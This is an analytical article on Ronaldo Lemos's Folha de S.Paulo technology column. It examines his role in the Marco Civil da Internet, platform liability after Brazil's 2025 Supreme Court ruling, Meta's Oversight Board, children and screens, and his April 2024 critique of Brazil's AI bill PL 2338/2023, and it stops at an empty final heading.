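# Ronaldo Lemos's Folha de S.Paulo column on technology, AI and regulation

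## Who is Ronaldo Lemos, and what kind of column does he write?

Ronaldo Lemos (born 1976) is a Brazilian lawyer, professor and television presenter who writes a weekly technology column in Folha de S.Paulo, a São Paulo daily and one of Brazil's largest newspapers. He is best known for his part in the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 law that sets out rights and duties on the internet in Brazil. In 2013 he co-founded the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), a research institute that republishes some of his columns in English.

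Lemos has worked in universities, law firms and public bodies, often at the same time. According to the Wikipedia biography *Ronaldo Lemos*, he earned his first degree and doctorate in law at the University of São Paulo and a master's at Harvard. He helped found the Rio law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV) in 2002 and ran its Center for Technology and Society until 2013. In those years he also adapted the Creative Commons licences to Brazilian law. Authors use these licences to give the public advance permission to reuse their work. He later taught at the Rio de Janeiro State University, at Columbia in New York and at Tsinghua in Beijing.

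Lemos began contributing to Folha in 2004 and became a columnist in June 2009, when the paper relaunched Folhateen, its supplement for teenagers. His columns are roughly 400 to 550 words long. In *Velocidade com que consumimos informação começa a ficar lenta*, Lemos (2017) wrote about people who play podcasts and lectures at one and a half times normal speed or faster. Folha noted beside the text that he writes on Mondays, though a column can carry an earlier date, such as Sunday 25 April 2021.

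### Where the Marco Civil came from

In 2006 someone filmed Daniella Cicarelli, a Brazilian model and television presenter, with her boyfriend on a beach in Spain, and the video spread on YouTube. Early in 2007 a São Paulo court's order in the case left many Brazilians unable to open YouTube. Brazil had no general law on what a website owed to its users or to the people who appeared on it, so judges improvised. ITS Rio's *Série Especial* (2018), a set of introductory essays on internet law, begins with the Cicarelli case.

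In May 2007, while Congress was working on criminal rules for the internet, Lemos published an article on the web portal UOL titled *Internet brasileira precisa de marco regulatório civil* ("The Brazilian internet needs a civil regulatory framework"). Civil rules settle who is liable to whom and what users may demand, and a breach normally leads to damages or a court order, whereas breaking criminal rules leads to prosecution. Lemos wanted the civil rules first. He argued this again a year later at a free-software forum in Porto Alegre, where he discussed a bill by Senator Eduardo Azeredo that made spam a crime. According to *Fórum debate falta de leis para internet e TV digital*, an account by the federal data-processing company Serpro, he called the criminal approach a great mistake because Brazil had not yet written civil rules for the internet.

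The Ministry of Justice took up the idea. Lemos formed a partnership with its Secretariat for Legislative Affairs in 2007, and the ministry put the framework out to online consultation in 2009 and 2010. The discussion outline, *Marco Regulatório Civil da Internet no Brasil* (2020 in the copy hosted by the media organisation ANDI), included headings on rights (privacy, the storage of connection logs, free expression, anonymity and internet access) and on the responsibilities of the companies and other actors involved. Becak and Longhi (2012) judged this form of popular participation unprecedented in Brazilian lawmaking.

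Sources differ on how much credit Lemos deserves for the law. His Wikipedia biography, which is flattering throughout, calls him its "creator" and credits him with drafting the first version of the bill from the public's contributions. Journalists have mostly given him a share of the credit. Melo (2017), in *10 perguntas para Ronaldo Lemos, especialista em direito digital*, an interview from before the Chamber of Deputies voted, introduced him as one of the law's originators, and Minozzo (2016) called him one of its fathers after seven years leading a collaborative effort.

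The account that shares the credit fits the record better, because officials and legislators did much of the work. The journal article *Entre a regulamentação e a censura do ciberespaço* names Pedro Abramovay, then secretary for legislative affairs at the Ministry of Justice, as the person responsible for the framework. Marivaldo Pereira, speaking for the same ministry, described the drafting at a hearing of Brazil's Senate (Senado Federal) while the government was still settling its text. Three more ministries (science and technology, communications, and planning) then signed the bill. In the Chamber of Deputies, the rapporteur, Alessandro Molon, held hearings in cities from João Pessoa to Porto Alegre and rewrote the bill several times. *Tabela comparativa da redação das versões do Substitutivo do Dep. Alessandro Molon* (Pimenta, Wagner and Canabarro, 2014) is a table comparing his versions.

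President Dilma Rousseff signed the law on 23 April 2014. Lemos told the Porto Alegre newspaper Zero Hora (2014) that some parts had improved before it passed, such as the removal of a requirement that companies keep servers in Brazil. He expected Brazilians to get used to the law as they had to the consumer code. Before the vote, he had told Melo that the law would end legal uncertainty about the internet. But Article 19, which made platforms liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order, remained unsettled.

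The most defensible description is that Lemos made the public case for a civil framework, helped design the consultation and wrote an early draft, and that the ministry and Congress turned it into law. He often writes about matters in which he is a participant, and he argued for the bill in Folha while it was pending. In May 2010 he presented it as the answer to a Brazilian and global trend towards criminalising what people do online. In September 2012 Lemos (2012) wrote that the country lacked the Marco Civil at a time when judges were curbing free expression, and that it was now up to Congress to vote.

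### How a column is built

*Cable Car Company to Ban Pictures of Sugarloaf Mountain* (Lemos, December 2023) is a good example, partly because Lemos is a participant in this story too. The column starts with a recent incident. ITS Rio had posted a photograph of Rio on Instagram to advertise a free research programme for foreign visitors. The photo, from a bank of freely licensed images, showed the mountain, its cable car, the cove and several neighbourhoods. The company that runs the cable car sent a formal notice accusing the institute of "unjust enrichment", "unfair competition" and "ambush marketing". It wanted ITS Rio to take the photo down and sign a promise never to use any image of the cable car park again. It also offered to discuss an authorisation.

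Lemos then connects the notice to his article from the week before, which was about protecting public digital assets, with India as an example, and had appeared on the day the notice reached him. He treats both as cases of one process, in which private owners take over spaces that should stay public. He cites article 48 of Brazil's copyright statute, which lets anyone depict works that stand permanently in public places, and adds that a cable car is a means of transport, so copyright hardly applies. The city's legal office had already told the company to stop. Lemos ends by extending the argument to "copyright trolls", firms that send notices by the hundred to assert rights they often do not have.

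The column closes with three short lines on what is out, what is in and what is next. The era when AI was only science fiction is out, AI that can identify photos and videos is in, and AI that can identify smells is next. The link to the column's subject, a dispute about a mountain, is loose at best, and the rest of the column has nothing to do with AI. Readers can understand this short forecast without having followed the legal argument.

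This is effective as advocacy, and the main legal point is easy to check, but it is weaker as a report of a dispute. The company's accusations, as Lemos quotes them, are mostly about competition and marketing, while his rebuttal is mostly about copyright. The programme was free and the post non-commercial, which partly answers the other accusations, but he does not develop that argument. He presents the company's side only through phrases from its notice. He also compares the company to trolls without giving the evidence this comparison needs, that it had sent notices to anyone else.

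Other columns also move from a striking case to a general worry, though online copies of the 2017 and 2021 texts lack the three-line ending. The column on speeded-up listening opens with a television channel that squeezed more than 34 hours of *The Walking Dead* into 24. It then cites research suggesting that people can learn from multimedia material at up to 1.8 times normal speed, and ends with a joke about slow listeners as cognitive zombies. Lemos (2021), in *Existirá uma IA de fato inteligente?*, begins with a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle and ends with several questions about rule by algorithms that do not understand what they produce.

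Lemos has to simplify some ideas to fit a column into five hundred words. In Searle's "Chinese room", a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook and so produces good Chinese answers without understanding any of them. Searle thinks this shows something about computers because the person does by hand what a computer does. In Lemos's retelling, there is a computer in the room and the person merely passes slips of paper to it. This version keeps Searle's conclusion but omits the step that was supposed to prove it.

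### The coverage around it

Readers of the big Brazilian papers read about AI mostly in news stories. In *Cobertura jornalística sobre Inteligência Artificial*, Essenfelder and Ranieri (2026) studied coverage from January 2024, about the time of the Sugarloaf column. They collected 134 texts containing the words "inteligência artificial" from the print editions of Folha and its Rio rival O Globo, then discarded those that mentioned AI only in passing. This left 104 texts, 52 from each paper. They coded each one by genre, section, subject, the event that prompted it, the number and type of its sources, and whether it treated AI favourably, unfavourably or neutrally.

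Economics and politics accounted for 65 of the 104 texts. Most texts had one or two sources, and seven had none. The most common kind of source was a quotation from another news outlet, followed by people from business, with academics well behind. A little over half the texts were neutral about AI, a quarter were positive and 22 per cent were negative, but the tone varied by subject. Economic stories linked AI to efficiency and opportunity, while political ones linked it to disinformation and loss of control, and no political text was positive. Environment and climate came up in two texts. Essenfelder and Ranieri conclude that the coverage was superficial and gave readers little help in debating the technology.

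Of Folha's opinion pieces, 60 per cent were negative about AI and none was positive, whereas 82 per cent of O Globo's were neutral. Lemos's column runs alongside pieces like these, but the results are not broken down by columnist, so they don't show what his own columns were like. The sample is also small, as the percentages imply roughly ten or fifteen Folha opinion pieces, from one month that included the Davos meeting. The article also gives inconsistent totals, with opinion making up over a third of the sample in the results and about a fifth in the discussion.

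Still, the comparison helps to place the column. Lemos brings in academic research, statutes and philosophy, which the news stories rarely did. He has also written about renewable energy for AI, which is close to a subject they almost ignored. But he doesn't add the variety of voices that Essenfelder and Ranieri found lacking, since the column presents only his own voice, and he has a number of other jobs.

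### Posts, money and disclosure

Several of those jobs relate directly to what he writes about. All the posts below were current in 2026, according to his Wikipedia biography as of March and, for all but the Folha board, the World Economic Forum's profile page, *Ronaldo Lemos*.

| Post | Since | Where it touches the column |
|---|---|---|
| Chief scientist and co-founder, ITS Rio | 2013 | Internet and AI policy |
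| Member, Meta's Oversight Board | May 2020 | What Facebook and Instagram leave up or take down |
| Partner for technology, Rennó Penteado Sampaio Advogados (law firm) | 2020 | Technology companies and their legal disputes |
| Board member, Stellar Development Foundation | April 2020 | Digital payments and blockchain |
| Member, Folha's editorial board | September 2021 | The newspaper itself |
| Member, Spotify's Safety Advisory Council | June 2022 | Hate speech and disinformation |

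He also helps write laws. He co-wrote Brazil's national plan for the internet of things (everyday objects connected to the internet), which the government adopted by decree on 25 June 2019. Six days later, his Folha column discussed the plan's approval. In 2025 he led the drafting of an AI law for the state of Goiás, after a public consultation that ITS Rio coordinated with Abranet, an association of internet companies.

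Disclosure of Lemos's affiliations has been uneven. In the Sugarloaf column he says that he is a member of ITS Rio, and the story would make no sense otherwise. In 2017 Folha's author line described him as a lawyer, the director of ITS Rio and the MIT Media Lab's representative in Brazil. It left out his law firm at the time, Pereira Neto Macedo, and his seat on the Mozilla Foundation's board. A reader who saw only that line could not have told whether a company discussed in the column was also a client of his firm, though author lines are short and none of these posts was secret.

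The institute's funding matters for the same reason. It has received money from Google at least once, through Mudamos, an ITS Rio app that lets citizens sign proposals for new laws. Mudamos won Google's Social Impact Challenge, a competition that funds non-profit projects, in 2016. ITS Rio names no funders in the English index of his columns, so readers who reach a column about a platform from there don't learn who funds the institute. His claims about platforms and AI companies are therefore worth checking against those of people with other interests, though none of this makes his arguments wrong.

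### Which columns are open to read

Folha has charged its regular online readers since June 2012. At first, anyone could read 40 texts a month for free, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Jornais correm para cobrar na internet, afirma analista* (2012). Some of Lemos's columns are free in Portuguese on other sites. The 2017 and 2021 texts, for instance, are on economist Luiz Carlos Bresser-Pereira's website. The book *Futuros Possíveis* (2012) covers the early years, with more than 300 of Lemos's articles from Folha and two other outlets.

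The largest open set of his columns in English is at ITS Rio, which lists 34 titles, a few of them by colleagues. A weekly column since June 2009 would come to about 900 texts by now, so the translations are a few per cent of the whole. ITS Rio, which Lemos co-founded, publishes them, so they are not a random sample. Most of the titles that can be dated are from 2020 or later, and they tend to be about AI, cyberattacks, deepfakes and Brazil's place in the world. No title mentions the Supreme Federal Court or PL 2338/2023, the bill to regulate AI. English readers therefore see more of Lemos explaining technology to the world than arguing with other Brazilians about Brazilian law.

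## How does the column think online platforms should be governed?

One of the two cases that brought article 19 before Brazil's Supreme Federal Court (STF) shows how the rule works. Users of Orkut, a social network run by Google, created a community to insult a teacher, calling her "ugly" and "unbearable", among other things. According to the court's official summary, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*, she asked Orkut to delete it. Orkut decided that the community broke neither the law nor its own policies, and left it up. She sued, and a court ordered Orkut to delete the community and pay her damages.

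Under article 19, a platform becomes liable only when a court has ordered it to remove specific content and it disobeys. The insulting post doesn't make Orkut liable, and neither does the teacher's complaint. Orkut may delete the community or refuse, and it owes her nothing for refusing, even if a judge later finds the community unlawful. Orkut had obeyed the court order, so it appealed to the STF against the damages. The main exception is in article 21, which covers private nude images that someone publishes without consent. For those images, a notice from the victim is enough, without a court order.

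The rule was partly a response to the lawsuits that multiplied before 2014, when there was no clear law. ITS Rio's *Vozes da Regulação* (2023), a record of the STF's public hearing that March, includes an account of these lawsuits, some from people with a real grievance and others from people who saw a chance to make money. Article 19 was meant to slow the growth in lawsuits, speed up trials and make claimants specify what they wanted removed. It was also meant to protect free expression. A company that risks damages whenever it rejects a complaint will tend to delete the post, so anyone who dislikes criticism can get it removed by complaining. In his 2012 column, Lemos had objected to judges who curbed free expression. Article 19 still left the decision to judges, but required them to issue a specific order.

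The main objection to the rule is that it let platforms ignore their victims without consequences. Almeida (2025), in *Big Tech, the Supreme Court and Brazil's New Era of Civil Liability*, calls the result near-total immunity. In the other case before the STF, someone created a Facebook profile in the name of a person who had no account and used it to insult people. Facebook received a report through its complaint tool and did nothing. It deleted the profile when a court ordered it to, then argued that article 19 spared it from paying, which was a good argument given the wording of the law.

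### What the court changed

On 26 June 2025 the STF ruled, by eight votes to three, that article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it did too little to protect fundamental rights and democracy. Until Congress passes a new law, the conditions for platform liability depend on the content.

| Content | What makes the platform liable |
|---|---|
| Crimes and unlawful acts in general, and accounts reported as fake | It receives a notice and fails to remove the content |
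| Defamation and other crimes against honour | It disobeys a court order, as before |
| Paid advertisements, boosted posts and networks of bots | No notice needed: the court presumes liability unless the platform proves that it acted diligently and in reasonable time |
| A closed list of grave crimes, including terrorism, child pornography, incitement to suicide, racism and attacks on democracy | It fails systematically to prevent or remove such content; for a single post, the notice rule applies |
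| Email, closed video meetings and private messages | It disobeys a court order, as before |

Under these rules, the victim of the fake profile would need only to notify Facebook, but the teacher would still need a judge's ruling because the insults were an attack on her honour. After that ruling, every social network would have to remove identical copies when notified. So the court kept the 2014 rule for posts where the fear of censorship is greatest. It also ruled out strict liability (liability without fault) and required platforms to set up a complaints system, give users due process, publish annual transparency reports and keep a legal representative in Brazil.

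The old worry applies again to the first row of the table, because "unlawful acts" is a broad category and a company that receives a notice must judge for itself whether the post falls within it.

The court settled the final text a year later in a unanimous vote on 17 June and gave platforms 60 days to adapt, Coutinho (2026) reports in *STF dá 60 dias para plataformas se adequarem às novas regras*. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *Brazil STF clarifies liability framework for application providers*, the platform and the author of the post now share liability for all of the damage after a notice, and the overall design stayed the same. The 2025 text applied only to the future, but according to Jornal de Brasília's *STF aprova ajustes em tese sobre Marco Civil da Internet* (2026), the 2026 version can also apply to lawsuits already under way.

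Lemos campaigned for the Marco Civil in Folha in 2010 and 2012, but his later position is unclear. No title in ITS Rio's English index of his columns is about article 19 or the ruling. The index is a small selection, so he may well have discussed both in Portuguese.

### The bill that stalled

Congress could have written these rules itself. On 30 June 2020 the Senate passed PL 2630/2020, the "fake news" bill, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Five days before the vote, Blotta (2020) complained in Folha, in *Por que o projeto de lei das fake news não pode ser*, that neither society nor the sectors concerned had debated it widely. Bucci (2020), in *Enganos e desenganos na lei das 'fake news'*, was more worried about its content and argued that a law should curb abuses but not define what is true.

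President Lula's government began backing the bill after rioters stormed government buildings in Brasília on 8 January 2023. It saw the bill as a way to make large technology companies liable when they failed to act against lies, according to the news site Brasil de Fato. The Chamber has never passed it. In January 2026, Brazil's Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) was still offering legislators ten principles for a law on social networks, according to its *revista .br* (2026).

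The English index has no column on PL 2630 either, so it is unclear whether Lemos shared Blotta's complaint. He may have, since he helped design the Marco Civil's long online consultation, which was meant to avoid that problem. But his past work is weak evidence of his view of a bill that changed a good deal between 2020 and 2023.

### A court paid for by the company

In May 2020, Facebook named Lemos as one of the first members of its Oversight Board, one alternative to both courts and legislation. Lemos (2020) introduced the board to Folha's readers in *Facebook's Oversight Board* on 12 May and told them that he was a member.

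Lemos began with the "right to be forgotten". In 2014 the European Court of Justice ruled that search engines must remove results about a person that are inadequate, irrelevant or excessive. Much of the work of deciding what those words mean fell to Google, which had received 2.4 million removal requests by 2018. Lemos objected that a company makes these decisions internally and, unlike a court, gives no public reasons. He argued that this stalls the debate about the criteria and gives an already powerful company more power. He proposed an outside body that would give its reasons in public and take account of human rights treaties.

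This is a good argument for published reasons, and it has mattered more since 2025, because the STF's notice rule leaves many more such decisions to companies. Klonick's *The Facebook Oversight Board*, a law journal article on how the Board came about, describes Facebook's Community Standards as a semi-public system of rules that has become a body of "laws" for more than two billion users. A board of 20 people may not be able to do much about a system of that size, and Lemos conceded that the Board would hear only a limited number of cases a year.

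A case reaches the Board when a user appeals or when Meta, Facebook's parent company, refers it. The Board publishes a description of the case and invites public comments. A panel of members then decides, and the full Board endorses the decision. Meta must follow the ruling on the post. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which the company doesn't have to adopt but must respond to within 60 days, according to the Oversight Board's *Public Comment Appendix*.

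In an early case from Brazil, a state medical council posted a notice on Facebook in March 2021 claiming that lockdowns did not work and that the World Health Organization condemned them. The notice quoted David Nabarro, who worked with the organisation, but left out his view that lockdowns are justified in a crisis to reorganise health systems and protect their staff. The post had about 32,000 views and nobody reported it. Facebook thought it broke no rule but referred it to the Board.

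ITS Rio's *Should It Be Removed?* (2021) discussed the case on 9 June, while the Board was still taking comments. It predicted that if the post stayed up, many would say the Board had endorsed its claims, and if it came down, others would call this censorship. ITS Rio lists the article beside Lemos's columns, but it carries no author's name or Folha label, so he may not have written it. It appeared 13 months after Lemos, the institute's co-founder, joined the Board, but does not mention his membership.

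The Oversight Board left the post up. It found some of the information inaccurate, which was worrying from a public institution during a severe pandemic, but saw no risk of imminent harm. It urged Meta to consider measures other than removal. That outcome is close to the aim of article 19, which is also to keep doubtful posts up.

Lemos argued that the Oversight Board is independent because of its design. Facebook gave it an initial 130 million US dollars that it could not take back, and the members serve fixed terms, cannot be fired and have no duty to please the company. The Board's criticism of Meta in a Brazilian case is better evidence of its independence. After Brazil's 2022 election, Meta's reviewers left up a post that broke the company's rules. Meta removed it more than two weeks later, only after the Board had raised the case, and by then the event that the post called for had taken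 place. The Board overruled Meta's original decision and criticised the company for having no measure of whether its work to protect elections succeeded.

Critics have mostly objected instead to how little power the Board has. The Daily Beast's *Facebook's Toothless, Authoritarian 'Oversight Board' Is Downright Trumpy* compared the members to well-paid corporate consultants and said they had only a tiny share of Facebook's decisions to review. The law article *Constitutional reflector* argues more carefully that the Board belongs to a self-referential system, which gives it a legitimacy problem because its decisions reach users in very different societies.

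Lemos wrote that Facebook "abdicates its final word". That is true of individual posts in cases the Oversight Board takes, but Meta still writes the rules and can keep them after hearing the Board's advice. Lemos doesn't mention the opposing arguments in the column, and he discloses his seat on the Board but not whether it is paid. He has a personal reason to care about the subject. In the Board's *Board Member Spotlight*, he recalls growing up under Brazil's military dictatorship and being upset that censors had cut scenes from the films he watched, including one of Sylvester Stallone's.

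### Children and attention

The columns on children deal instead with the time people spend on platforms and what they give away there. *Sharenting* (Lemos, 2023) is about parents who post pictures of their children. Lemos cited a survey in which 77 per cent of American parents did so, and a British estimate that a child has 1,500 pictures online by their fifth birthday. These pictures can help to train AI models and can make a child identifiable, for instance by the pattern of the iris, and the child may later resent the exposure. Lemos asked parents to think twice about posting but made no demands of the platforms.

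Fourteen months later, Lemos was much more alarmed. In *It Is Time to End Childhood in Front of Screen*, Lemos (2024) reports that the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones for a decline in young people's mental health. In the United States, depression and anxiety among young people rose by 50 per cent between 2010 and 2019, and suicide among those aged 10 to 19 rose by 48 per cent. Rates had been stable until smartphones spread. Haidt wants no smartphones or tablets before 14, no social media before 16, phone-free schools, and more free play and independence.

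Lemos plainly agrees with Haidt, and the column is weaker because he gives only Haidt's side. Two things that both rise after 2010 may share a cause or be unrelated. Lemos says Haidt considered other explanations but doesn't show how he ruled them out. The column's Brazilian figure, a 47 per cent rise in teenage suicide, covers 2016 to 2021, so it starts well after the supposed turning point and ends in the pandemic.

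The column criticizes platforms, saying they gain far more from children's heavy use of them than the children do. Yet it ends by calling for a pact among "families, schools, and communities", without mentioning the companies or Congress.

Lemos filled that gap in August 2026, when he presented his book *O Monge, o Iogue e o Faquir* ("The Monk, the Yogi and the Fakir") at a technology fair in Rio. Palmeira (2026) reports the talk in *Precisamos olhar para as pessoas ao invés dos celulares*. Lemos said that people chose which links to click in the early days of the internet, whereas algorithms now aim to keep them on the platform for as long as possible. He cited research that Brazilians look at their phones for an average of nine hours a day. The monk, the yogi and the fakir stand for command of the emotions, the mind and the body, and most of the book's remedy is for individuals to recover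 that command. He said the book was not a manifesto against technology, but also that individual effort was not enough and that laws must set limits on new technologies. Palmeira does not specify the laws or limits.

By then Brazil already had a law, the ECA Digital, passed in September 2025 and in effect from March 2026. It requires companies to check users' ages rather than take their word, link the accounts of under-16s to a parent's or guardian's, and limit features that prolong use, such as videos that play automatically. They may not profile children to target advertising. They must also remove content that violates children's rights when the victim or certain others notify them, without waiting for a court order. The law is less strict than Haidt about access, since a 13-year-old may use social media through a linked account, but it requires much more of platforms than anything in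 Lemos's two columns. Lemos's 2026 complaint about algorithms is close to the reasoning behind the law's limits on prolonged use.

### Did he change his mind?

Lemos has become more concerned about screens. In a 2017 column he treated sped-up listening as a curiosity, but in December 2024 he treated the same habit as a symptom, describing young people who found a film at normal speed "unbearable". In October 2023 he appealed to parents' judgement, a year later he promoted age limits, and by August 2026 he was calling for laws.

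The evidence does not settle what Lemos now thinks about platforms' liability for what users post. He supported the Marco Civil in his 2010 and 2012 columns, wanted an outside check on companies' decisions about content in May 2020, and has not argued in any later column that a platform should be liable for a post before a court has ruled on it. Wanting limits on addictive design does not commit him to that position, since someone can believe both that Orkut owed the teacher nothing for refusing her request and that no company should keep a 12-year-old scrolling past midnight. A dated statement from Lemos on the 2025 ruling would be needed to show whether he still believes that Orkut owed her nothing.

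## What does the column say about Brazil's AI bill, and is it right?

PL 2338/2023 would require far more of whoever runs a program that decides who gets social assistance than of whoever runs an automatic irrigation system, though the two may use similar AI. Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) use this comparison to defend the bill in Folha, in *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*. Nobody would have to explain the irrigation system's decisions or carry out an "algorithmic impact assessment", a study of how a system may affect people. The assistance program would face stricter requirements of this kind because a family could lose its income through a mistake.

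### How the bill works

Senado Federal's *Pauta da 22ª Reunião* (2024), a set of Senate committee papers, summarises the original version of the bill, which had 45 articles. A preliminary assessment sorts each system by risk. The bill bans uses of "excessive risk" and places special duties on high-risk systems, which are listed in a public database. Companies must set up internal controls and report serious incidents to the authorities, who can impose penalties. Separate chapters cover companies' liability for damage and the rights of people affected by AI systems.

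Later versions of the bill refined the high-risk category. By September 2024, a listed system could avoid being classified as high-risk if it did not decide the outcome, as Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade group, told the Senate committee.

The National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) would coordinate enforcement. Brasil de Fato (2024) describes a national system, supervised by the ANPD, that brings together state bodies, self-regulatory organisations and experts. Bioni and his co-authors add that existing regulators would apply the law in their own sectors, with advice from a panel of scientists and a committee of industry, academia and non-profit groups.

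Copyright had no chapter of its own in the 2023 bill but became one of its most disputed parts. The bill would make AI developers pay rights holders, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026). Well-known artists came to watch the Senate vote. The lawyer Luis Fernando Prado had argued to senators that strict copyright rules would make AI less safe and less reliable, because developers need a wide range of legally available works to train it well. He doubted that search engines would exist as we know them if such rules had applied from the start. Lemos does not discuss copyright in his column on the bill.

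### From the jurists' draft to the Chamber

In 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed a commission of jurists to write a fuller AI bill than the several short ones already in Congress. The Chamber of Deputies had passed one of those, PL 21/2020, which has ten articles and consists mostly of principles. A judge of the Superior Court of Justice chaired the commission, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor and one of Bioni's co-authors, was its rapporteur. The commission worked from March to December and produced a report of more than 900 pages with a draft bill, which Pacheco introduced in 2023.

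A temporary Senate committee then took over, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, with four senators recorded against, according to the bill's official log, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). It reached the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

The bill then stalled in the Chamber. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put off the vote and said progress depended on talks with the Senate, as Lins reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). In July the vote was postponed until after the October elections. On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according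 to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Caldero described it as still in the Chamber on 5 November, and there was no sign of a vote by early December. Brazil therefore has no general AI law two years after the Senate vote.

### The column of April 2024

Lemos (2024) wrote *What is Brazil's Vision for Artificial Intelligence?* on 9 April 2024, after the Senate had announced that it would pass the bill by the end of that month. He thought this was far too soon. His main objection was that the bill followed the EU AI Act, which might not suit Brazil and was still untested, since it would not fully apply until 2026. He also complained that the Senate had consulted too little and that the final texts mostly reflected lawyers' views.

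Lemos wanted Brazil to decide what it wants from AI before regulating it. He argued that there was time for this because the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) had already dealt with the most urgent danger, AI in the 2024 elections. He also cited a report by the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU) that criticised the bill.

### Is the bill a European copy?

The bill's basic design follows the EU AI Act, which also prohibits some uses, classes others as high-risk and treats the rest more lightly. Prado, who wanted changes to the bill but did not oppose it outright, told senators that it was based on the European rules.

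Bioni and his co-authors say the bill is in no way a copy, because it went through four substitute texts in the Senate, the European law runs to over 200 pages, and Europe chose centralised supervision while Brazil relies on its existing sector regulators. But they are describing the text of December 2024 and Lemos was describing one from before April, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Mendes is also defending a bill that grew out of her own commission's draft. One difference they claim, that Brazil regulates AI "ex post" (after the fact), is doubtful, since the 2023 bill included a preliminary risk assessment and an impact assessment is not much use if it comes only after the harm.

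Prado's objection was more specific than Lemos's. In Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), the transcript of a hearing on 4 September, he says that Brazil had perhaps imported Europe's obligations without its exceptions. He said the EU Act has exceptions for systems still in testing and for open-source systems (those whose code anyone may reuse), while the Brazilian text had neither. The April 2024 text did exempt testing and research that stayed off the market, so either senators had dropped this exemption by September or Prado thought it too narrow.

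ITS Rio made much the same complaint a month after the column, in a technical note for the rapporteur titled *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024). The note compares articles of the bill with articles of the EU Act and proposes new wording, much of it taken from the EU Act. The institute wanted Brazil to adopt Europe's duty to create regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision, as well as its priority access for small firms and its exemption for scientific research.

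Lemos makes the wrong objection in his column, or at least puts it too broadly. If European rules were unsuitable for Brazil because they were European, his own institute, ITS Rio, should not have been asking for more of them. A better objection is that the Senate adopted the burdens of the European rules but left out much of the relief. ITS Rio overstates this in one place, by reading the EU exemption as covering research systems that are on the market. The article it quotes covers systems developed and "put into service" only for research, and putting a system into service is not the same as selling it.

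Lemos was right that the EU Act was untested. A Brazilian company trying to learn from Europe's experience in April 2024 would have found none, and in September 2024 Lang reminded the committee that the European Commission had until February 2026 to issue guidelines with practical examples of what counts as high-risk. This was a reason to wait or to write a flexible law, but it doesn't show that the European approach is bad. Brazil did wait, and the Chamber still has not voted, though the year Lemos named is almost over.

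### Did society have a say?

Lemos wrote that business, academia, civil society and scientists had no meaningful opportunity to contribute. The number of hearings makes this claim hard to accept without qualification.

| Stage | Date | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Jurists' hearings | April–May 2022 | 54 speakers, 12 hearings |
| Jurists' international seminar | June 2022 | 24 speakers |
| Written submissions to the jurists | 2022 | 103 |
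| Senate committee hearings | October–November 2023 | 83 speakers |
| *Lemos's column* | *9 April 2024* | |
| Senate call for comments | 24 April–22 May 2024 | Over 2,000 pages in the first two weeks |
| Senate plenary debate | June 2024 | 16 speakers |
| Senate committee hearings | July and September 2024 | 32 speakers, 4 hearings |
| Chamber committee hearings | June–September 2025 | 11 hearings with outside speakers |

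There had been 161 speaking slots before the column appeared, though some people may have filled more than one. Lemos does not mention that Celina Bottino, ITS Rio's projects director, filled one at a hearing about elections and information on 31 October 2023.

Lemos's complaint is stronger if it is about the method. In the Marco Civil consultation, anyone could comment online and read everyone else's comments as they arrived. The Senate did not work like this. Gomes wrote in his report that Congress, unlike a public consultation, simply receives submissions, analyses them and decides. He argued that this did not make the process undemocratic, and that casting doubt on it would weaken representative government. He has a point, since voters elect senators to make these decisions, but publishing the submissions would not have reduced the senators' power to decide.

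The dispute sharpened after the column. Gomes's office gave the public two weeks to comment on his new text. ITS Rio's *Requerimento por transparência na consulta pública do Projeto de Lei 2.338/2023* (2024), a formal request dated 17 May, asked the Senate to publish all the contributions, which it had not yet done. The Senate had already extended the deadline to 22 May, but ITS Rio still thought the time too short. In its technical note, the institute added that Congress never explained which suggestions it had accepted or why, whereas Brazil's central bank does so in its own consultations.

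However, the same request praises the earlier stage, saying that the jurists had published every contribution in full and by topic, in text and on video. This weakens the column's broader claim that society had largely been left out. Lemos was right about the openness of the drafting, and the Senate's behaviour in May gave him better evidence than he had in April. But he was wrong to suggest that the groups he listed had hardly been heard.

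He also cited Europe's four years of drafting as an example of patience. Brazil has now been working on its bill for more than four and a half years, counting from the jurists' first day, 30 March 2022.

### Did lawyers dominate?

Lawyers dominated the first draft, since the Senate assigned it to a commission of jurists. The hearings were more mixed. On 3 July 2024 the committee heard the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat, a professor of medicine, the heads of two start-ups, and representatives of Google, the banks and voice actors who dub films. According to the list in the Senado Federal transcript, at least four of the 16 speakers at the plenary debate in June were lawyers or law professors.

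Lemos, himself a lawyer, took part by video in the September hearing on self-regulation and good practice. Three of its five speakers were lawyers. Two of the five represented industry associations, and none represented workers, consumers or artists. By that point, the balance between companies and the people affected by AI was arguably a bigger problem than the number of lawyers.

The Chamber's hearings support the same conclusion. Rodrigues, Nóvoa and Mendonça (2025), in *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, sorted the outside speakers by sector. Companies supplied 33.1 per cent, government 27.7, civil society 21.6 and the technical and scientific community 15. Three consecutive hearings in August 2025, on competitiveness and infrastructure, had no civil society speakers. The study did not check whether self-described civil society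 groups were speaking for companies, so the corporate share may be higher. Its publisher, Data Privacy Brasil, is not neutral, because Bioni is one of its directors and it had supported the bill in the Senate. But the speakers' names are public, so anyone can repeat the count.

### Strategy first, and no hurry

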